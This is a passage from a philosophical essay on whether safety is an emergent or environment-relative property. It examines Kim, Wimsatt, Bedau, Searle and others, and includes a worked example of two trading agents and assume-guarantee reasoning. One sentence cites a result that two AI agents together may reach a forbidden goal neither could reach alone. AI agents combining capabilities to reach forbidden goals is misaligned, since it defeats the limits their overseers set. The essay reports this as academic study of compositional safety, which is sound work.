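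Endicott has a different reason for thinking that the model needs more than one object. He dates Kim's third step to a 2005 book, although it is already in the 1999 article, and argues that the step requires an explanation in terms of parts. For example, water expands when it freezes because its molecules bond into a more open structure than in the liquid. To understand why the water as a whole expands, we have to look at the molecules and their bonds. Otherwise, he says, we would be like someone who explains how a machine moves its arms by saying that it contains another machine that moves them.

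The parts in Endicott's examples are all inside the object. He notices that some properties of water may involve things outside it, since water is clear in a glass but blue in the ocean, but he chooses freezing as a more straightforward case. Safety is more like the colour, because explaining it often means describing the people, walls or weather around the system as well as its parts.

These examples are a problem for the form of Kim's model, but they don't make safety any more emergent. An engineer can explain why the fireworks store is safe by describing the wall's thickness and the largest explosion the store could produce. The reduction works if we let a role belong to one object while the filler includes things around it. The store's safety then reduces to facts about the wall and the houses as well as the store.

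### Whether "unacceptable" has a causal role

The definition in the first step relied on the idea of a loss, and therefore on the word "unacceptable". If this means only that the people concerned in fact refuse to accept an outcome, Kim's method probably still works. Refusing to accept something is a state of mind with typical causes and with typical effects, such as protests, lawsuits and new regulations. Kim thinks cognitive states of this sort are much easier to define by their causal roles than feelings are.

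It is much harder if "unacceptable" means that people *ought not* to accept the outcome. Kim lists several theories of what connects values with facts. Ethical naturalists define words like "good" in factual terms, such as what people desire, so they might be able to complete the first step. Non-naturalists deny that such definitions are possible. They think that certain facts necessarily go with certain values, and that we recognise these connections through a moral sense. Kim compares this view to emergentism, which also includes basic connections that nobody can explain further.

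A non-naturalist could therefore say that safety is irreducible, but the irreducibility would come from the evaluation, not from how the system's parts combine. A loose brick on a ledge above a busy pavement is unsafe, and a non-naturalist will say that we can't define in purely factual terms why the risk to pedestrians is unacceptable. If that made the brick's lack of safety emergent, emergence would require no interacting components, and engineers could not use it to explain why a reactor is harder to analyse than a brick.

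Kim's more general reason not to count this as emergence is that irreducibility is far too common to be enough. He observes that number theory is irreducible to hydrodynamics, but nobody thinks that numbers emerge from flowing water.

One of Kim's own examples is an evaluative property. He writes that the beauty of a sculpture "emerges" from physical properties of the marble, such as its shape, colour and texture. His point is about causation, that a sculptor can make the marble beautiful only by giving it the right physical properties, and he may be using "emerges" loosely. But people disagree about beauty at least as much as they disagree about acceptable risk, and Kim does not seem to think this rules out the example.

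### What Kim's criterion excludes

A defender of the strong objection could give up premise 7 and rely on Kim's criterion alone. Mitchell (2012), in *Emergence*, shows that none of the properties scientists now call emergent would then qualify. Mitchell's examples include the flocking of birds, the colour patterns on mammals and the division of labour among social insects. They would fail because scientists learn about a property by finding out what causes it and what it causes, so they can define anything they can measure in the way Kim's first step requires.

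She also thinks that Kim's method misses what interests scientists about these cases, which is how the property of the whole came about and how it then affects the parts. Kim only compares a property of the whole with a property of the parts at one moment to determine whether they are really the same.

Mitchell illustrates this with honey bees. A forager who returns to the hive with nectar waits for a younger worker to unload it and put it in an empty cell. If most of the cells are full, the younger bees take longer to find an empty one, so the forager waits longer, which makes her less likely to go out again. The bees together determine how much nectar the hive has, and that amount influences what each bee does next. The early blood tests in a crowded emergency department can work similarly, because the delay they cause changes what each doctor does next.

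Simple rules can be enough to produce this kind of organisation. Mitchell and Rob Page simulated bees that responded to different levels of a stimulus and changed the stimulus by working. A crude division of labour appeared just because the simulated bees lived together. Fewell and Page found the same result when they forced normally solitary ants to interact.

Kim could accept all of this and still deny that the bees show emergence in his sense. Mitchell's account of the hive is a good example of Kim's three steps, because it identifies what regulates foraging and explains how. She objects that he assumes a complete description of the parts, whereas every real description leaves something out. She adds that in a chaotic system even immeasurably small differences at the start can lead to very different outcomes. But Kim asks what would follow from *all* the facts about the parts, and he says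 that difficult calculations don't make a property any less predictable. So the limits of measurement don't refute him, though they are a serious problem for someone forecasting an accident.

Mitchell is more convincing when she argues that scientists need a word for what flocks and hives have in common. She acknowledges that she and Kim may have different aims, and Kim grants that a non-classical concept of emergence might still be fruitful. Several philosophers have proposed one. Marras (2006), in *Emergence and reduction*, would count a property as emergent if it is distinct from its base, even if the base explains it. Sartenaer, in *Sixteen Years Later*, replaces Kim's single definition with separate theoretical, explanatory and causal varieties. For Kim, a property is not emergent if lower-level processes fill its causal role, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this as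 one way a weakly emergent property can depend on its base.

If we adopt Kim's criterion, then, safety isn't emergent, but neither is a flock of starlings. Few safety engineers would feel refuted by this.

### Searle on environment and interaction

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, the philosopher John Searle draws a distinction closer to the one behind the objection. He starts with features that a whole has but its elements may lack. A stone might weigh ten pounds, for instance, although none of its molecules does. We can calculate some of these features from how the elements are "composed and arranged", and sometimes also from their relations to the rest of the environment. Searle's examples are shape, weight and velocity. We can't work out other features from composition and environmental relations alone, and have to explain them by causal interactions among the elements. He calls these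 "causally emergent" and gives solidity, liquidity and transparency as examples.

Searle distinguishes ordinary emergence from a "much more adventurous" kind, in which a feature of a system has causal powers that the interactions of the system's elements cannot explain. He can't think of anything that is emergent in that sense. His ordinary kind is much less demanding than Kim's, since the solidity of ice counts as emergent even though we can explain it by describing how the molecules behave.

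His distinction supports the modest objection, because it implies that a feature isn't emergent just because we need facts about the environment to work it out. We can tell that the gun in the shopping mall is more dangerous than its duplicate in the desert just by knowing where the people are, so that difference gives us no reason to call safety emergent.

But the distinction doesn't support the strong objection. Searle says that a feature is causally emergent if it can't be worked out from composition and environmental relations alone, which allows the feature to depend on the environment. A list of the reactor's parts, a plan of their arrangement and a map of the neighbourhood would not tell us that a gearbox low on oil could lead to a release. We would also need to know how the warning signal affects the computer, how the computer affects the valves, and how the water affects the reaction.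 So the danger is causally emergent by Searle's wording, even if it also depends on who lives nearby.

Perhaps we shouldn't put too much weight on Searle's parenthetical remark about the environment. In a later definition, which Ananth quotes in *The Scientific Study of Consciousness*, Searle contrasts emergent properties only with what we can deduce from the composition and movements of a system's small elements, and leaves the environment out.

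Searle's category is also very broad. A gun fires because the trigger releases a firing pin, the pin strikes the primer, and the primer ignites the powder. These are causal interactions among the gun's elements, so its ability to fire is causally emergent. So is its reliability, which Leveson contrasts with safety. If Leveson meant emergence in Searle's sense, she would be right that the safety of a complex system is emergent, but she could not use emergence to distinguish safety from reliability.

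## Whether a property can be both emergent and environment-relative

Kim's criterion implies that safety is not emergent, but it doesn't support premise 7 of the objection, that extrinsic and standard-relative properties are never emergent. Some philosophers have thought this premise obvious, at least for properties that consist in relations to other things. In *Emergence within Social Systems*, Silver quotes Tim Crane's remark that calling relational properties emergent would be "somewhat perverse", and reports that Derk Pereboom makes nearly the same point. One clear example of a property that is both extrinsic and emergent would refute the premise.

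### Four combinations

Whether a property is extrinsic depends on whether perfect duplicates can differ in it. Whether it is emergent depends on how the whole gets it from the parts. If these are separate questions, there should be an example for every combination of answers:

| | Not emergent | Emergent |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | the mass of a heap of stones | being an electronic oscillator |
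| Extrinsic | the weight of the heap | the stability of the heap |

The heap's mass and weight are both sums, but only the weight depends on gravity.

*Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems* (Wimsatt, 2006) uses an oscillator as an example. When an engineer connects an inductor, a capacitor and a resistor in a closed loop with a voltage source, the circuit oscillates, although none of the components does so alone. A perfect copy contains the same loop, so it is an oscillator too. Engineers can calculate the frequency from the properties of the components, so the oscillation is emergent in a weak sense, which Wimsatt thinks is what scientists generally mean by the word.

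The stability of the heap matters most here, because premise 7 implies that its cell should be empty. Whether the heap stands depends on which stone rests on which, and removing one stone may bring down the rest. Wimsatt includes the stability of a rock pile among his examples of emergence, and adds that the pile must stay in a constant force field. A perfect copy on a lorry could therefore collapse when the driver brakes, while the original still stands in a garden. So stability is emergent by Wimsatt's test even though it is extrinsic by the duplicates test.

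A defender of premise 7 could reply that this example conflates two properties. Both heaps have the property of being stable *under steady gravity*, which is intrinsic and perhaps emergent. Whether the lorry brakes is extrinsic, but it has nothing to do with emergence. I think this analysis is correct, but it does little to support the strong objection. Whether the heap stands here and now still depends on how the stones support each other, and an engineer predicting whether it will fall can't ignore that. Premise 7 would then be only a rule about which of these properties we may call emergent.

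### Dependence on the parts

The best reason for accepting premise 7 is that an emergent property is supposed to depend on the parts of the thing that has it. If a property can change while the parts stay the same, it seems to depend on something else. In *The Material Mind*, Kistler makes it a condition of emergence that a system's emergent properties cannot change unless the properties of its parts do. The stability of the heap and the safety of almost anything would fail this condition.

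Kistler introduces the condition to exclude properties that come from outside the material world, such as a "spiritual" property that God might impose on a brain. Gravity and bystanders are part of the material world. His own example of an emergent property also seems to violate the condition. He says that when someone looks at a red tomato, her perceptual state is emergent, and that her brain, the rest of her body and her environment together determine it. If the environment helps to determine the state, two people with identical bodies could differ in it. Excluding divine intervention requires only that physical facts determine an emergent property, and these could include facts about the surroundings.

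Jessica Wilson's theory of emergence leaves more room for the environment. In *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, Wilson (2024) writes that the features of a large-scale thing are "at least in part" a function of the features of whatever composes it. In *Replies*, Wilson (2024) also accepts Bellazzi's argument that the biochemical functions of vitamin B12 are weakly emergent from its structure. The same structure can play different roles in the body, including in making DNA and forming blood cells, so structure alone doesn't determine which role a molecule is playing. Someone could object that every B12 molecule has the capacity for all these roles and lacks only the opportunity, which is why the heap of stones is a cleaner example.

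Silver goes much further and argues that being a pawn in chess is emergent, as is being a five-dollar bill. A chip of wood that happened to break off a tree in the shape of a pawn would not be one, because a pawn has to stand in the right relation to a game whose rules people have already set. For Silver, the property depends on physical facts, many of them distant or in the past, but is not identical to any of them. He agrees with Crane that a bare relation isn't emergent, but thinks that a relation to a system can give an object a new, emergent property. If he is right, the other half of premise 7 is also false, because people choose the rules of chess just as they choose a limit on benzene.

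I doubt that this helps anyone who wants to call safety emergent. As Silver says, no interaction among the molecules of the wood makes it a pawn. If safety were emergent only in this way, its emergence would have nothing to do with how a reactor's parts interact. Silver also acknowledges that the philosopher Brian Epstein, who has made similar points about social groups, refuses to call this emergence. Epstein thinks he has shown only that facts about a group can depend on more than its members.

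### Wimsatt's tests for a mere sum

Wimsatt approaches emergence backwards. He first works out what it would take for a property of a whole to be nothing more than the properties of its parts added up, which he calls being "aggregative". Any property that fails to be aggregative is emergent. An aggregative property has to meet four conditions:

1. It stays the same if we swap the parts around or replace them with equivalent ones.
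2. If we add or remove parts, it changes at most in amount.
3. It stays the same if we take the system apart and regroup the pieces.
4. The parts do not help or hinder each other in any way that affects it.

Mass meets all four, but very few other properties do. Even volume fails, because salt dissolved in water takes up less room than the salt and the water did separately.

"Adding up" can include multiplication. If one amplifier doubles a signal and the next triples it, the chain multiplies the signal by six in either order, and Wimsatt counts this as aggregative. But he points out that the result assumes a single chain and perfect amplifiers, which are idealisations that are easy to overlook. In a network with parallel branches, it can matter which amplifier goes where. Real amplifiers distort signals that are too weak or too strong, so their order matters even in a chain.

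Kistler objects that the fourth condition isn't enough to identify emergence, because the stones in a heap attract each other by gravity, yet the heap's mass is still the sum of their masses. But Wimsatt's condition covers only interactions that affect the property in question, and the attraction between the stones makes no detectable difference to the heap's mass.

The four conditions test a property by rearranging, adding, removing and regrouping a system's parts while the environment stays the same. Weight meets the conditions in a uniform gravitational field and the stability of the heap does not, though both are extrinsic. Wimsatt distinguishes a property's sensitivity to conditions inside the system from its sensitivity to conditions outside it, and his analysis of emergence concerns the first kind. A property can be sensitive to both. He warns biologists against treating fitness as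 something an organism has by itself, when it is a relation between the organism and its environment.

Under Wimsatt's conditions, an extrinsic property can be emergent, but being extrinsic does nothing to make it emergent. This counts against the strong objection and supports the modest one.

### Bedau's requirement of simulation

Many more properties are emergent by Wimsatt's conditions than by Bedau's definition. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) starts from a system's "microdynamic", the rules for how the states of its parts change. A state of the whole is weakly emergent if someone could derive it from these rules and the system's external conditions, but only by simulation.

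Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It takes place on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The R pentomino, a pattern of five living cells, grows and throws off debris so irregularly that the only known way to find out whether it ever stops is to run the game. *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* reports that it settles down after 1,103 steps.

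Bedau compares this with a simpler rule, under which no cell ever dies and a dead cell comes alive if any neighbour is alive. A single living cell then grows into a square that is 2*n* + 1 cells wide after *n* steps. We can calculate its width after a million steps without going through them, so the width is not weakly emergent. If such a shortcut exists, the property is not weakly emergent, even if nobody has found the shortcut. Bedau admits that the line isn't sharp, since some properties can be derived without simulation in principle but not in practice.

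The environment can affect a weakly emergent outcome. Bedau's "external conditions" include the starting state and anything that later enters the system. Suppose the system is a patch of the grid containing an R pentomino, and a glider, a small pattern that travels diagonally, enters from outside. A collision could change when the debris settles, or whether it does. Two patches that start out identical could therefore have different futures, and we would still need a simulation that includes any incoming glider to predict either one.

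But Bedau also requires the emergent state to consist entirely of the intrinsic states of the system's parts and their arrangement. A reactor's overheating meets this requirement because it happens inside the reactor. Its lack of safety does not, because that also depends on the neighbours and how much risk to them is acceptable. Taken literally, then, Bedau's definition allows a hazard to be weakly emergent, but not the resulting lack of safety.

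This is the most support the weaker accounts give premise 7, and it isn't much. Bedau calls his definition the core of a family of related notions, which he expects people to extend to new contexts. He doesn't argue that an extrinsic property couldn't belong to that family. The restriction also makes little practical difference, since an engineer who can find a hazard only by simulation has the same problem whether or not we call it emergent.

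### Simpler descriptions

*Unsafe at any AUC* defines a property as emergent if its description is simpler at the system level than at the component level. This definition allows extrinsic properties, because a brief description can mention the system's surroundings. For example, "The motorway is jammed because the football has just finished" refers to an event outside the motorway, but is still much shorter than an account of what each driver did.

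The difficulty is deciding what counts as a description in terms of components. I think "the sum of the parts' weights" counts as a short description of an aircraft's weight in terms of its parts. If only a list of every part's weight counted, weight might seem emergent, because it is one number and the list could fill a book. But accepting the short description makes the account depend on whether there is a simple rule for combining the parts, which is close to what Wimsatt's conditions test. *Unsafe at any AUC* itself attributes the emergence of safety to interactions and dependence among components, so the difference between the accounts may be small.

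### Contextual emergence

Contextual emergence is the account most favourable to environment-relative properties. *Contextual Emergence of Physical Properties* (Bishop and Ellis, 2020) classifies relations between levels by whether the lower level supplies necessary conditions for a higher-level property, sufficient conditions, both or neither. If it supplies both, the property reduces to the lower level. In contextual emergence, the lower level supplies some necessary conditions but no sufficient ones, and the context has to supply the rest. For example, flowing water requires elementary particles, but their existence doesn't guarantee that any water will flow.

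A good example is a layer of fluid heated from below. In the right conditions, the fluid organises itself into circulating cells, which then constrain how the fluid inside them can move. An identical layer with no heat under it would not keep circulating, so the fluid's ability to maintain the cells is extrinsic as well as emergent. Jennings describes this case in *Book Review of Emergence in Context*, a review of a book by Robert Bishop, Michael Silberstein and Mark Pexton. The review also describes fireflies, which sometimes flash in unison across a large swarm. Researchers think they do this only in particular environmental conditions.

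The basic definition includes too much. An aircraft's parts are necessary but not sufficient for its weight, which also requires a planet nearby. A gun's parts are necessary but not sufficient for the danger it poses in a shopping mall. If contextual emergence required nothing more, Mühlberg's processor would be a perfect example, and nearly every other extrinsic property would qualify too. The modest objection would then be wrong, but only because "emergent" would mean little more than "dependent on context".

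Bishop and Ellis can avoid this by relying mainly on "stability conditions", which make a state exist and persist despite small disturbances. Temperature is one of their main examples. A single molecule doesn't have a temperature, but a gas does once it has settled into an equilibrium that it returns to after a small disturbance. Nothing comparable happens when someone carries a gun into a mall. With this requirement, contextual emergence includes the circulating fluid and probably excludes weight. The context also need not be outside the system, since it can include constraints the whole system places on its parts.

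Silberstein (2017), in *Strong emergence no, contextual emergence yes*, recommends contextual emergence as more explanatory than strong emergence. Jennings also favours it, but she notes that committed reductionists claim some of the same neuroscience findings as support for their own view. She couldn't see from the book's description alone why we should prefer the emergentist reading. Her complaint is fair, because a reductionist can agree that the heat under the fluid matters and add it to the list of physical facts.

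### What "relational" means in functional-semantic emergence

Safety researchers who study people and technology working together have proposed another type, functional-semantic emergence, and use it to explain the contrast between Safety-I and Safety-II. They think organisations can control non-emergent problems retroactively, through rules and procedures, but that emergent problems require proactive control, in which experienced people notice subtle information and act because they recognise the kind of situation they are in. The secretary who phoned the doctors about an unusual treatment plan would be a good example.

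The proposal also uses the word "relational", which the safety researchers mean in the sense that weight is a relation between mass and gravitational force. Without gravitational force, they say, weight is an unrealised potential. The word can also describe relations among a thing's own parts, such as having longer legs than arms, but the researchers don't mean it that way.

Since weight is extrinsic, "relational" in this sense seems to mean extrinsic too. If emergent properties can be relational in this way, premise 7 is false. But weight isn't emergent, so being relational can't be what makes a property emergent. In functional-semantic emergence, a property must instead be emergent because of how people interpret and respond to what is happening around them.

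### Two trading agents

Suppose two automated trading agents each send 60 orders a minute to an exchange that fails if it receives more than 100. Either agent alone is safe, but together they send 120 and the exchange fails. If the exchange's owners raise its capacity to 150, the same two agents are safe together. Here the system is the pair of agents, the environment is the exchange, and the standard is that the exchange must not fail.

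The danger depends on the environment, and testing each agent alone wouldn't reveal it. But it arises only because the agents' rates, 60 each, add up to 120, which exceeds the capacity. Neither agent reacts to the other, and anyone who knows the two rates and the capacity can see the problem.

Now suppose the agents take turns sending orders, each at 1.2 times the rate the other just used. The first sends 10 orders a minute, the second answers with 12, the first answers with 14.4, and so on. After *n* responses the rate is 10 × 1.2ⁿ. It reaches about 89 at the twelfth response and 107 at the thirteenth, when the exchange fails. An agent with no other agent to respond to would stay at 10. Raising the exchange's capacity to 150 only delays the failure until the fifteenth response.

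We can't tell whether an agent that answers at 1.2 times its partner's rate is dangerous until we know how the partner responds. If the partner answered at 0.8 times the agent's rate, every pair of responses would multiply the rate by 0.96, and it would never rise above 12. If the partner answered at 0.9 times the agent's rate, every pair would multiply it by 1.08, and the exchange would eventually fail.

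The accounts give different verdicts on whether the danger is emergent:

| Account | Steady agents, 60 orders each | Agents that answer each other |
|---|---|---|
| Wimsatt | the total, no; the overload, yes | yes |
| Bedau | no | no |
| *Unsafe at any AUC* | no | doubtful |
| Contextual emergence, basic definition | yes | yes |
| Contextual emergence with stability conditions | probably not | probably not |

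The steady agents' total meets all four of Wimsatt's conditions, so it is not emergent. But whether they overload the exchange is a yes-or-no matter, and adding the second agent changes the answer from no to yes, which violates the second condition. Wimsatt's examples include the critical mass of nuclear fuel, which violates the same condition (and also the fourth, because neutrons from one part of the fuel split atoms in another). The overload is therefore emergent, strictly speaking, but so is an overloaded lift, and I suspect most people would take this as a reason to look at the total instead.

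The agents that answer each other violate the fourth condition, since each makes the other send faster. Their arrangement matters, because the growth stops if they are disconnected. One could object that their multipliers combine like those of amplifiers in a chain, which Wimsatt counts as aggregative, but this chain exists only because each agent listens to the other.

Neither danger is weakly emergent by Bedau's definition, because both can be calculated by a shortcut. For the agents that answer each other, the shortcut is to divide the logarithm of 10 by the logarithm of 1.2, which gives about 12.6, and round up to 13. If there were thousands of agents following different rules, there might be no such formula. The danger could then be weakly emergent, though it would still fail Kim's stricter criterion.

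The other verdicts are less certain. "Each agent answers at 1.2 times the other's rate" is a short description in terms of components, so it is hard to call needlessly complicated, though it would become so with more agents and rules. Both dangers meet the basic definition of contextual emergence because the agents can't overload an exchange unless one exists. Requiring stability conditions seems to exclude both, since the steady agents' total doesn't need any and a runaway rate is unstable.

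Both dangers are relational in the way weight is. The overload is a relation between the rate of orders and the exchange's capacity, and without an exchange it would be only a potential. Knowing that the dangers are relational doesn't help decide whether either is emergent.

### Checking the parts one at a time

Engineers often call safety emergent because each part can pass its own test while the whole is unsafe. The steady agents show that this can happen through addition alone. Rushby, in *Emergent Misbehavior*, describes a more complicated version. Engineers prove that components A and B together have some desirable property, and that A and C together have another. When they connect all three, the first property disappears because C sometimes does something, such as failing, that unexpectedly changes how A and B interact. Rushby says this is why the US aviation regulator certifies only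 complete aircraft and engines.

He thinks that the causes of such misbehaviour "all come down to ignorance", since engineers analyse simplified models and don't know everything about the real system. This is plausible for his example but doesn't fit every failure of part-by-part checking. Someone could know both trading agents' rates exactly and still approve each agent separately, because the test checks only whether an individual agent sends more than 100 orders a minute. Emergence in Bedau's sense isn't a matter of ignorance either, since a being who knew every rule and could calculate almost instantly would still have to go through the steps.

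Checking each part separately can also succeed when there is emergence. Suppose an engineer fits each trading agent with a limiter that stops it from sending more than 50 orders a minute. The steady pair now sends at most 100 a minute, which the exchange can handle. The agents that respond to each other still drive each other's rates up, and this is as emergent as before by Wimsatt's conditions. But the rate reaches 50 at the ninth response and stays there. To show that the exchange is safe from either pair, the engineer only has to test each limiter separately.

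The limit of 50 is half the exchange's capacity, so it suits this exchange but not every exchange. If the owners moved the exchange to a cheaper computer that failed above 80 orders a minute, both limiters would still pass their tests, but the steady agents would crash it.

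## Counting the environment as part of the system

A systems engineer can accept that a gun is safe in a desert and dangerous in a shopping mall, and still say that safety is emergent. The engineer can reply that the gun is only part of the system. If the system also includes the person holding the gun and everyone within range, the shoppers are components, not part of the environment. A perfect copy of this larger system would contain the same shoppers in the same places, so the danger is no longer extrinsic. It arises from interactions inside the system, which depend on where the shoppers stand and which way the gun points.

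### Dobbe's case for a wider boundary

Roel Dobbe, who studies AI systems at Delft University of Technology, applies this reply to AI. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds to the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts wrote before an AI summit in Paris. The report defines a system as one or more AI models combined with other components, such as a user interface or content filters. Dobbe objects that this definition leaves out the users. He thinks it also hides remedies, because staff training, working procedures and outright bans all fall outside the system as defined.

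Two of Dobbe's examples show that safety differs from reliability. Pilots can safely use AI weather forecasts that are sometimes wrong, because they receive fresh measurements and are trained for sudden weather changes. People with bad intentions can use even an extremely accurate face recognition system to marginalise a group. He concludes that AI models cannot be safe in isolation, and that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron.

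The forecasts are a good example of interaction, because the pilots and the measurements make up for the model's errors. The face recognition example mainly shows that it matters who has the software. An identical copy that a museum uses to sort old photographs might harm nobody, so this is much like the gun in two places. Dobbe's wider boundary covers both examples, but it doesn't show that they have the same explanation.

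### Ryan on scope

Systems theorists usually explain emergence by levels, with molecules at one level and living things at a higher one. Ryan (2006), in *Emergence is coupled to scope, not level*, objects that this is circular because they also use emergent properties to define the levels. He replaces levels with two simpler ideas, scope and resolution. The scope of a description is the set of components inside the boundary, and its resolution is how much detail it gives about them.

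Ryan concludes that a change of resolution alone never gives a system a genuinely emergent property. Two descriptions with the same scope but different resolutions are like a sharp photograph and a blurred copy of it. Anyone with the sharp photograph can blur it, so any pattern in the copy was already in the original, though it may have been hard to spot. Ryan applies this even to outcomes that we can find only by simulation, which Bedau calls weakly emergent.

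A change of scope is different, as Ryan shows with a method for sharing a secret. In the simplest version, someone chooses a secret number, draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at that number, and gives two people one point each. The two points fix the line and reveal the number. One point alone leaves every number possible, because a line can be drawn through it from anywhere on the axis. (The real method uses arithmetic that keeps all the possible numbers equally likely.) Examining one point in more detail doesn't help, because only the pair contains the secret.

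Ryan calls a property genuinely emergent if a set of components has it but no smaller part of that set does. Similarly, Spera (2026) proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that two AI agents may together reach a forbidden goal that neither can reach alone, if the goal requires a capability from each.

Ryan also discusses a key that opens a certain door. People may say that the key has an "emergent behaviour", since a description of the key alone doesn't include opening the door. He thinks they are crediting the key with a property of the key and lock together. If he is right, systems engineers may call the safety of a plant emergent, but not the safety of a valve. Mühlberg's claim about the processor in a hot country would need the same correction, because the emergent property would belong to the chip and the air together.

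### Each component is part of the others' environment

Computer scientists have a formal method that treats components in this way, called assume-guarantee reasoning. Rushby (2011), in *Composing Safe Systems*, describes the basic version, which has three steps:

1. An engineer proves that component A will behave in way *p* as long as its environment behaves in way *q*.
2. The engineer proves that component B will behave in way *q* as long as its environment behaves in way *p*.
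3. The engineer connects A and B, "each becoming the environment of the other". Each now supplies what the other's proof assumed, so the pair behaves in both ways.

The last step looks circular, and Rushby (2001), in *Modular Certification*, warns that such reasoning can be unsound. For example, if two people at a door each follow the rule "go through once the other has", both can follow it forever without either going through. But the reasoning works for a rule such as "stay within the limit at each step if the other has stayed within it so far", because neither component can be the first to exceed the limit.

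Rockwell Collins' *Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models* (2016) gives a numerical example. Components A and B each need an input below 20. A's output is always less than twice its input, and B's output is always less than its input plus 15. Component C adds two numbers. The engineers want the whole system's output to stay below 50 whenever its input is below 10.

Suppose that all the numbers are whole, that A sends its output to both B and C, and that B sends its output to C. If the system's input is 9, A's output is at most 17. This is low enough for B, whose output is then at most 31, so C's total is at most 48. We can work this out without knowing how A and B work inside.

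If the input rises to 10, the total could reach 52, even though every component still meets its guarantee. If it rises to 11, A's output could be 21. That breaks B's assumption, so we can no longer conclude anything about B. The inertial unit on Ariane 5 had the second kind of problem, since its software relied on an assumption about horizontal velocity that the new rocket broke.

This method is the best support for the boundary reply. In a proof about B, it makes no difference whether an input comes from another component or from the weather. Dependence on an input can be extrinsic to B and also internal to the system that contains B.

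### Overlooked assumptions

The method works only if somebody states the right assumptions. Designers of general-purpose components often don't know what the components will connect to. Rushby says they would need good luck or "unusual prescience" to make their assumptions and guarantees fit. He proposes calculating the weakest assumptions under which a component works.

His example is a pair of identical processors that do the same calculation. A checker compares their answers and raises an alarm if they differ. An automated tool looked for ways a wrong answer could still get through, and Rushby describes adding an assumption to rule out each one until the tool found no more. Some of the assumptions were obvious, such as that two faulty processors must not give the same wrong answer.

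Another was less obvious. The part that distributes the input might send a different wrong number to each processor, and both numbers might lead to the same answer. If the processors square their inputs, 3 and −3 both give 9, and the checker will accept that answer even if the correct input was 2. A designer can prevent this by making the checker compare the inputs too. Rushby regards finding assumptions and finding hazards as two aspects of the same task, since each missing assumption corresponds to a way the system can go wrong.

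Physical components can also affect each other in ways that their specifications don't mention. A tyre designer normally considers the runway, the weight of the aircraft and the heat from the wheels. But if a tyre on Concorde disintegrated, the pieces could puncture the fuel tanks in the wings. The same tyre might not pose this hazard on a different aircraft. Rushby therefore wants certification to include assumptions about how components behave when they fail, and evidence that one failure will not set off a series of worse ones.

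Rushby's case of components A, B and C is an abstract version of the same problem. Engineers have proved a property for A and B, and adding C destroys it. *On Emergent Misbehavior* calls this an unanticipated interaction or an overlooked assumption. The second name suggests that the proof was correct for an environment in which nothing like C disturbed A and B, and that the engineers changed this environment when they connected C. Taking a processor to a hot country changes its environment in a similar way.

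Black and Koopman (2009), in *System safety as an emergent property in composite systems*, start from safety goals instead. They give mathematical definitions of emergent and composable behaviour, and Rushby summarises the idea with the example of a self-driving car. "No collision" is a goal for the car, but the word "collision" has no meaning for its brakes, steering or accelerator. Engineers therefore look for a local goal for each component, so that achieving all of them is equivalent to avoiding collisions. If the goal is emergent, they may need an unknown extra element, *X*:

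*There is no collision if and only if the brakes, the steering and the accelerator all meet their local goals and X is true.*

Engineers then try to make *X* as small as possible. Black and Koopman tested their approach on a semi-autonomous vehicle by monitoring the goals of the system and its subsystems while it ran. The subsystem monitors detected some violations of the system's goals but missed others, so the subsystems' goals together did not fully cover the system's goals. *Emergence in Multi-agent Systems* (2025) similarly defines emergent effects by a mismatch between the true specification of a whole system and its local approximation.

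The problem is that *X* can include two very different things. A lorry could hit the car from behind even if the brakes, steering and accelerator worked together perfectly, so *X* would have to cover the lorry as well as any unexpected interaction inside the car. Engineers could separate the two by first stating their assumptions about other traffic and then seeing what was still missing. Rushby instead criticises the approach for its "impoverished view" of how local goals combine when components interact. A goal for the brakes may need to depend on what the steering is doing, which assume-guarantee reasoning allows.

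### How far the boundary has to go

Blom, Everdij and Bouarfa (2016), in *Emergent Behaviour*, draw the boundary of the air transport system widely enough to include people, technical equipment and procedures at airlines, airports and air traffic centres. But a perfect copy of this system would be less safe if a volcano were filling the sky with ash, so its safety still depends on its environment and is therefore extrinsic too. Widening the boundary again would raise the same problem for the larger system, unless it took in the whole universe, which has nothing outside it.

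Ryan's rule for where to stop is to list the properties that identify the system, find the smallest set of components that has each property, and draw the boundary around all of these sets. For the secret number, the boundary contains two points. The rule is much harder to apply to safety, because safety often depends on the absence of something. With the gun in the desert, a hiker could walk over the next dune. However many objects we include, we still have to assume that nothing else will turn up.

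Engineers usually draw the system's boundary somewhere convenient and state assumptions about what lies beyond it. Rushby, in *Scientific Certification*, says that an evaluation has to consider the application and the environment because otherwise "the problem recurses", since the thing evaluated is only part of a larger system that needs its own evaluation. Passenger aircraft, for example, are certified on the assumption that nobody will perform aerobatics in them. Engineers who make such an assumption keep the evaluation manageable, but they also concede that safety depends on something the evaluation does not control.

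It may be impossible to list all the assumptions. Koopman (2025), in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, questions a British defence standard that defines a safety case for "a given operating environment". Self-driving cars encounter unexpected obstacles and unfamiliar vehicles, in surroundings that change and that nobody has fully defined.

The objection's first premise, that a system can be safe in one environment and unsafe in another, is therefore still true of every system that anyone could certify. But engineers can use the boundary reply to answer the charge that they are confused. Someone who calls safety emergent because it depends on operators and bystanders may be talking about a system that includes them.

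### Putting the regulator inside the system

Widening the boundary might also deal with the second premise, that safety depends on standards. Fraunhofer IKS's *Closing the Gaps* describes standards and regulations as expressing society's expectations about acceptable risk. If we count the regulator as part of a chemical plant's system, the plant's legal limit becomes a fact about the system, and every perfect copy of the system has the same limit.

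Including the regulator in the system shows which risks the regulator accepts, but not whether those risks are acceptable. Counting the mine owner who ignores miners' deaths as part of the system would not make his mine any safer. Two people could also agree on every fact about the larger system and still judge it by different standards. Dobbe counts the marginalisation of a group as a safety concern, while a traditional engineer might call it an injustice but not a safety problem. Including more people in the system would not settle that disagreement.

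Ryan's rule for drawing boundaries needs a standard first, because it starts from a list of properties. If the only loss that counts is a bridge's collapse, the system might consist of the bridge, its traffic, the ground and the wind. If suicides count too, the system has to include the people who walk across, and perhaps the local mental health services. Similarly, Rushby points out that a system can meet every requirement that engineers verified and still fail because of a requirement nobody thought of. Someone has to realise that an outcome matters before anyone can check whether the components might jointly produce it.

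### Whether "emergent" becomes too easy

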